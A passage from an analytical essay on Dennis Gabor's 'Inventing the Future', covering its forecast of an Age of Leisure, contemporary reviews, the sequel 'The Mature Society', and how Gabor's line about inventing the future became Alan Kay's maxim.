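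Gabor's view suggests that people would shrink from free time if offered it, while Marcuse's suggests that they would take it once advertisers and employers left them alone. The OECD mentions a shift in workers' preferences towards fewer hours as one possible reason for the strong employment of recent years. This counts slightly against Gabor, although wanting a shorter week is very different from wanting no work at all. Marcuse's theory also has a weakness, because when a worker says he would rather have a car than a free Friday, its defenders can always dismiss his need as false.

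Two economic explanations do not assume fear or manipulation. The Swedish economist Staffan Linder argued in 1970 that most people who have more time than they need to enjoy their goods will work more and buy more. In the same year Gilbert Burck of *Fortune* magazine argued that the time saved in making goods goes into providing services, where productivity is harder to raise. Veal's figures support Burck, since 21 million of the 22 million workers added to the American labour force between 1968 and 1980 went into services. Whether this was a defence mechanism depends on whether the services were worth having, and most people would not call nursing or teaching needless.

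Gabor later moved some way towards Marcuse and Galbraith. In a 1973 lecture, preserved in TIB's *The Predicament of Mankind*, he complained that "we are being manipulated to consume and to waste" and that good Americans were supposed to buy big cars to give work to Detroit. Unlike Marcuse, he believed the consumer society was worth saving, because it had brought security to hundreds of millions of people. By then he was more worried about scarce oil than about abundance.

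### Living without necessary work

Gabor's case does not depend entirely on the date, since people might still be unfit for leisure on this scale if it came in 2063. Reformátusok Lapja (1972), a Reformed Church periodical, summarized the danger as demoralization from too much leisure "for people unequipped to make use of it". The evidence for such demoralization is mixed. Unemployment makes many people miserable, but the unemployed are usually also short of money and respect, and Gabor's leisured majority would not be. Pensioners in rich countries are a better comparison. Many live contentedly for years without a job, though most can look back on a working life, and few people think less of them for having stopped.

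Gabor's main proposal is a change of values. According to Franklin, Gabor argued that industrial production and the saving of lives could not be the supreme values of an automated, overpopulated society, and that people must learn to value knowledge and beauty for their own sakes. He had a point about production, since a society that admires only output will have little respect for people who produce nothing. Demoting the saving of lives is much harder to defend, and leisure values do not require it. The proposal also does not say who would bring the change about, and by Gabor's own standard it is only the purpose of a social invention, not the invention itself.

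Gabor is more definite about what would not work. On page 85 he says that adults will have to find "other pastimes than playing with young children". On page 156 he dismisses do-it-yourself hobbies as imitations of work, and remarks that the West has come no nearer to Eastern meditative repose than angling. He hopes that Westerners can take something from the East that will be "better for the restless Western mind than alcohol or opium", but he admits that attempts so far have been unfruitful and that Western "work addiction" and Eastern quietism mix as badly as oil and water. He recommends no practice or teacher. Yoga and meditation have since become common in the West, but people use them largely to rest from work, without the change in values that he wanted.

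Education for leisure gets only a couple of pages, by Veal's account, but here at least it is clear that schools would have to provide it. They should prepare young people for material comfort by encouraging creativity and enthusiasm that come from within. Gabor's model is Mozartian man. Mozart's life was short, hard and tragic, he writes on page 201, yet his work owed nothing to his sufferings and everything to "his innate rich and happy nature". Gabor needs this example to counter the common belief that great art comes from suffering, which would mean that an age of comfort could produce none.

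Mozart's example shows at most that torment is not always the source of creative work. He did suffer, so nobody can check what he would have written in comfort, and he also worked extremely hard for money. The word "innate" is a bigger problem, because if the happy nature is inborn, a school can protect it in the few children who have it but cannot give it to the rest. Gabor would have done better to claim that most children are curious and inventive until something discourages them, which would give teachers a task they could carry out.

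Franklin summarises the goal as a life of abundance and satisfaction for the common man and of creative struggle for the uncommon man. This fits badly with the premise that people must have meaningful work to stay healthy. If abundance can satisfy ordinary people, the premise is false of the majority and the Age of Leisure threatens only a gifted few; otherwise, ordinary people need a struggle too. Gabor could reply that they need only modest tasks that feel useful, but somebody would have to provide these tasks, and a task that exists only to keep people busy looks much like the needless work he had classed among the defence mechanisms.

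In *The Mature Society* he accepted something like this. Kirkus Reviews (1972), which found the book elitist, reports that he wanted to separate work from production, greatly enlarge the service sector, and model schools on the British public schools of the nineteenth century. Maddox adds that Gabor wanted to find jobs for nearly 30% of the labour force, who would otherwise be unemployed, and to move many tycoons and public officials into the schools. These proposals are far more specific than those of 1963 and give governments and teachers definite tasks, but they concern a much smaller group than the idle majority of the earlier book. Gabor also now wanted to preserve effort and hardship, whereas Mozartian man was supposed to create out of happiness alone.

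Gabor remained confident that education could change people. In the 1973 lecture he said that monasteries had taught men to embrace poverty, and that the Ottomans had turned Christian children from the Balkans into janissaries, soldiers who wanted nothing more than to die gloriously in battle. He asked why it should not be possible "to put a little more sense into us". But monks choose their order and the Ottomans took the janissaries from their families, so neither example shows how an ordinary school could change children as much when they go home every afternoon to parents who have a television and no need to work.

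## How reviewers and readers responded

Only a few 1960s reviews of *Inventing the Future* are easy to find, and two of them appeared in university magazines, so they are a poor guide to opinion in the wider press. The earliest, by the science writer Nigel Calder in *New Scientist* on 28 March 1963, matters most because it contains the first known rewording of Gabor's thesis. In two sentences that Quote Investigator reproduces, Calder explains Gabor's basic approach as "we cannot predict the future, but we can invent it" and calls him "essentially optimistic".

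The review's title, "How to be dignified though useless", must refer to the majority in the Age of Leisure, whom automation would leave with nothing necessary to do. "Useless" is a harsher word than Gabor's "idle", and a better one, because someone with plenty of hobbies is not idle but may still feel that nobody needs him. Gabor was optimistic despite his subject. He expected people to avoid nuclear war, slow population growth and invent their way out of shortages, and he thought they could invent a way to live with leisure too.

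Joel Franklin's review in Caltech's magazine, *Engineering and Science*, came about three years later, almost certainly in the first half of 1966. Franklin gives Gabor's age as 65, and the Royal Society's catalogue gives Gabor's date of birth as 5 June 1900, so Franklin was writing before June 1966. A reader's letter printed beside the review responds to an article from December 1965.

Franklin called the book extraordinary, praised its "brilliant literary style" and compared reading it to a series of coffee-shop conversations with "the most learned and witty of your colleagues". He could also be harsh. In January 1967 the magazine printed his review of *In the Name of Science*, by the political scientist H. L. Nieburg. Franklin described that book as a "violent, opinionated, reckless diatribe" against science, industry and military research, and said he was reviewing it only because it had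 become famous and was therefore dangerous. His harshness towards Nieburg gives his praise of Gabor more weight, but it also shows where his sympathies lay. Nieburg had attacked the scientific establishment, whereas Gabor was a fellow applied scientist who thought mankind solved technical problems more readily than any others.

Franklin found only one serious fault in the book, its complacency about nuclear war. Malinda Berry had criticized the same part the year before, for different reasons. Since an admirer and a sceptic identified this weakness independently, it is probably real. Franklin did not object to Gabor's view that saving lives could not remain a supreme value, though many readers would have found this harder to accept than anything Gabor wrote about missiles.

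Franklin's summary also blurs the distinction between forecasts and inventions, on which Gabor's thesis depends. He lists Gabor's answers to five world problems as "inventions". Spending 2% of national income on the technology of poor countries could count as a social invention, but the first answer on the list, that there will not be an all-out war, is a forecast. Franklin's quotation marks around "inventions" suggest that he may have noticed the difficulty.

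### Readers who worried about leisure

Veal mentions one paper that took up Gabor's analysis, Margerison's "Hopes and fears for the age of leisure" (1967), and thinks it "adds little". This seems a little hard on Margerison, who concluded that governments should help to shorten working hours, so as to spread the shrinking demand for labour, especially unskilled labour, as fairly as possible. If machines left people a tenth of the present work, then in Gabor's picture one worker in ten would keep a full-time job and the other nine would have none. If everybody shared the work, each would have about four hours a week. People would still have most of their time to fill, but nobody would be useless in Calder's sense. The plan's weakness is that the work could not be shared so evenly if the remaining jobs demanded skills that most people lack.

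It is hard to tell how much of the interest in leisure was due to Gabor, because other people held very similar views. *Time*'s essay *The Futurists*, which Magill's *Working towards the Millennium* dates to the week of 25 February 1966, gives one estimate that by 2000 only 10% of Americans would be working and the rest would in effect have to be paid to be idle. *Time* thought this less radical than it sounded, since only 40% of the population had jobs at the time, and expected the meaningful use of leisure to become a major problem. The essay ends with what *Time* considered the futurists' chief message, that man "can and must choose his destiny". Millions of people could thus have met both of Gabor's main themes in passages that do not mention him.

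*Magill*, an Irish magazine, later criticized the futurists of the *Time* essay for naively assuming that everybody would share equally in the benefits of technology. The criticism partly fits Gabor too. He took for granted that the idle majority would receive the luxuries of the Age of Leisure, though he did not expect human nature to make that age easy.

Later scholars have often remembered forecasts of this kind as cheerful. Veal wrote his survey in response to a 2007 Leisure Studies Association conference, whose website described how postwar pundits had heralded leisure as "a form of utopian progressiveness". He found the original writers much more ambivalent. Gabor, for example, ranked leisure with nuclear war among the dangers to civilization, and the theologian Robert Lee warned in 1964 that a working week of 25 or 30 hours was "a definite threat".

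### Readers who wanted to invent futures

Orville Freeman, the US Secretary of Agriculture, quoted Gabor in May 1968 at a manpower conference in Stillwater, Oklahoma, in a speech about migration from the countryside to the cities, which he considered a national problem. He gave Gabor's thesis in Calder's wording, then cited the sociologist Wilbert Moore on revolutions' need for utopian images. Freeman's use of the saying is closer to Gabor's intentions than many later ones, because he was concerned with the shape of a whole society and wanted people to picture the future before they set about producing it.

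The ecologist Garrett Hardin used the same wording three times in "Making Error Creative", an essay in a 1970 collection about the near future. The first time, he credited "the engineer Dennis Gabor" and drew a moral that is not in Gabor's famous passage, that we are "responsible for what we say". He seems to have meant that talking about the future helps bring it about. If so, a forecast can be a kind of invention, and a warning succeeds when people act on it and prevent what it describes. Gabor could have defended his forecast of the Age of Leisure this way.

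Hardin's second use was more defensive. Faced with questions that only a prediction could answer, he replied that we cannot predict the future and "can only invent it". This is a fair use of Gabor, but it can become an excuse, because someone who proposes a new institution still has to say what it will probably do, even though no one can know the whole future. The third time, Hardin added that "we had better start now".

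In a 1971 article for *Management Decision*, also titled *Inventing the Future*, W. Simmons placed Gabor in the tradition of H. G. Wells, J. B. S. Haldane, Aldous Huxley and George Orwell, but considered him more optimistic than some of them. Simmons thought the book had been ahead of its time and that planning practice was catching up with it. He gave the book's date as 1967. He also said it had received "some recognition", which suggests it was not famous.

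In Simmons's summary of the book, choosing a future was the prerogative of "inspired humanists, of poets and writers", not of scientists or machines. Yet Gabor expected little of artists in his 1967 address. If the summary is correct, he had either lost faith in poets by then or adapted his message to an audience of engineers.

The intellectual fashions of the time help to explain why the thesis appealed to such different people. The historian Jenny Andersson (2012) describes a current of thought, represented by Ossip Flechtheim among others, that treated the future as the hope for a better world rather than something to predict. By the end of the 1960s its adherents were calling it futures studies. They were united chiefly by distrust of the forecasts of nuclear strategists and other "whiz kids". Gabor rejected prediction as firmly as they did, but he also relied on the strategists' case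 for deterrence. His sentence about inventing futures doesn't mention deterrence, so people who would have disliked half the book could happily quote it.

Some of these thinkers also had a more democratic idea than Gabor of who should invent the future. *Time* reports that the French writer Bertrand de Jouvenel suggested showing several possible futures on television and letting the public vote for one. Voters would still be choosing among other people's ideas, but they could at least reject the futures that a gifted minority preferred.

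### From Calder's paraphrase to Kay's maxim

Calder presented his version as a summary of Gabor's approach, but by 1968 Freeman was introducing it with "Dennis Gabor once said". Nobody has shown that Freeman took it from *New Scientist*, and two people could have arrived independently at such a natural paraphrase. Quote Investigator calls Calder's version "stylistically improved". Gabor's sentence has two passive verbs and an unexpected plural, while Calder's uses "we" as the subject of both halves. This makes it much easier to say aloud, which helps explain why it replaced the original.

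The computer scientist Alan Kay is responsible for a different saying, "The best way to predict the future is to invent it." In a 1998 email he recalled saying it "in a fit of passion" in 1971, at a meeting between Xerox planners and researchers at PARC, the company's research centre in Palo Alto. The earliest printed example Quote Investigator found is from April 1982, when *InfoWorld* described it as a maxim of the PARC researchers. Bonnie MacBird, who met Kay while working on the story of the film *Tron* and later married him, wrote that several people at PARC had heard him say it at the time he claims. She did not know him in 1971, so she must be relying on what others told her. The evidence that Kay coined the maxim is good, but the evidence for the exact year is mostly memory.

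The sayings then multiplied, and famous names became attached to them:

| Earliest record | Wording | Who receives the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | The future cannot be predicted, but futures can be invented. | Gabor, correctly |
| 1963 | We cannot predict the future, but we can invent it. | Gabor, though the wording is Calder's |
| 1979 | The way to cope with the future is to create it. | The chemist Ilya Prigogine |
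| 1982 | The best way to predict the future is to invent it. | Kay, and sometimes Gabor |
| 1982 | The best way to predict the future is to create it. | The management writer Peter Drucker, and others |
| 2009 | You cannot predict the future, but you can create it. | Drucker, and sometimes Gabor |

Steven Lisberger, the director of *Tron*, is the first person on record as using the fifth version. He had heard Kay's maxim at a meeting about the film. Atari, where Kay was chief scientist, printed the same version in an advertisement two months later. By 2008 a US Commissioner of Social Security was attributing a variant to Abraham Lincoln, though there is no evidence that Lincoln said it. The sixth version comes from a book about Drucker by William Cohen, who remembered it from Drucker's classes. BBVA OpenMind's *Dennis Gabor, “Father of Holography”* presents this exact sentence as a quotation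 from *Inventing the Future*.

Kay's maxim does more than paraphrase Gabor, because it recommends invention as a way of predicting, while Gabor recommends invention because prediction is impossible. Kay offered the maxim in August 1982 to managers who wanted to know how to plan future products. It is sensible advice for that purpose, since a laboratory that can build a portable computer, and decides to, can predict that there will be one. The fuller version begins by advising people not to worry about "what anybody else is going to do". Gabor could hardly have accepted this, because in his account other people's inventions keep changing what is possible. Kay's method works as long as the inventor controls the result, usually until the product leaves the laboratory.

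Kay and Gabor were more alike in attitude than in reasoning. When Kay explained the maxim in 1983, he said it showed that "we're not helpless", which is very like Gabor's declaration that we are masters of our fate. This similarity may be why people still confuse them. TechRadar chose Kay's maxim as its quotation of the day and credited it to Gabor in the headline, then printed Gabor's real words underneath. It also said that Kay took the idea from Gabor, but offered no evidence. Kay could have come across Calder's wording, which was circulating before 1971, but he mentions no source in his email.

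The same article has a better illustration of Gabor's claim that nobody could foresee inventions. It reports that in 1962 he thought it possible in principle to send documents over telephone wires, but expected the equipment to remain too expensive for practical use. His forecast failed because later inventions made fax machines cheap.

### The Mature Society, a different book

Gabor returned to the Age of Leisure in *The Mature Society* (1972), nine years after *Inventing the Future*. Critics of one book were not necessarily criticizing the other. Penguin reprinted *Inventing the Future* in 1972, according to an Australian library catalogue, so new readers could compare the two.

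John Maddox, then editor of the scientific journal *Nature*, reviewed the new book for *The Spectator*. He found it gloomy, but "more erudite and interesting than most of the doomsday literature". Gabor called himself an optimist, but Maddox thought the book would make its readers pessimistic. The book opened with rebellious students, absenteeism, drugs and violent crime, which Gabor took as proof that education and prosperity do not bring enlightenment. Maddox's criticism does not apply to *Inventing the Future*, which Calder and Simmons found optimistic and Franklin found too optimistic about war. Gabor already feared in 1963 that comfort would demoralize people, and by 1972 he believed it was happening.

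Kirkus Reviews (1972) judged Gabor's vision "as elitist as it is improbable". He wanted to use social engineering to weed out potential troublemakers and "power addicts", and to supplement intelligence tests with an "ethical quotient". Maddox dismissed the quotient as "an Eysenckian nonsense", a reference to Hans Eysenck, a psychologist known for his work on intelligence and personality tests. The charge of elitism applies at least as strongly to *Inventing the Future*. An ethical test might keep somebody out of high office, but under the 1963 book's population scheme, officials would have decided which couples could have a third child, partly by beauty and heredity.

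"Improbable" fits *Inventing the Future* even better than its sequel. In 1963 Gabor had promised the Age of Leisure within a generation, and almost a third of that generation had passed when Maddox observed that it was "as far round the corner as ever". But Maddox's attack on the Club of Rome's computer models concerns only the sequel, since the club did not yet exist when Gabor wrote the first book.

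*Kirkus* also accused Gabor of Anglo-American ethnocentricity and "complete ignorance of anthropology". His remarks in the 1963 book about the "earthly paradises" of Samoa, Burma and Bali are open to the same complaint. But he also asked there what the West could learn from the East, which suggests he did not think his own culture had all the answers.

Both reviewers objected that *The Mature Society* neglected the poor countries. *Kirkus* said that Gabor ignored them, while Maddox said that Gabor recognized the duty to help and then set it aside. That complaint is unfair to *Inventing the Future*, which proposed spending 2% of rich countries' income on the technology of the rest of the world. But Maddox also asked whether people who need a challenge could find a greater one than rescuing the developing nations, and this question does apply to the earlier book. In 1963 Gabor had described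 a rich majority without meaningful work and a poor world with an enormous amount of work to do, yet he accused intellectuals who turned to "the problems of backward countries" of taking refuge there. He could have treated the work needed in the poor world as part of the answer to the lack of work in the rich one. That would have required a much larger effort than he proposed, since 2% of income would employ only about one worker in fifty.
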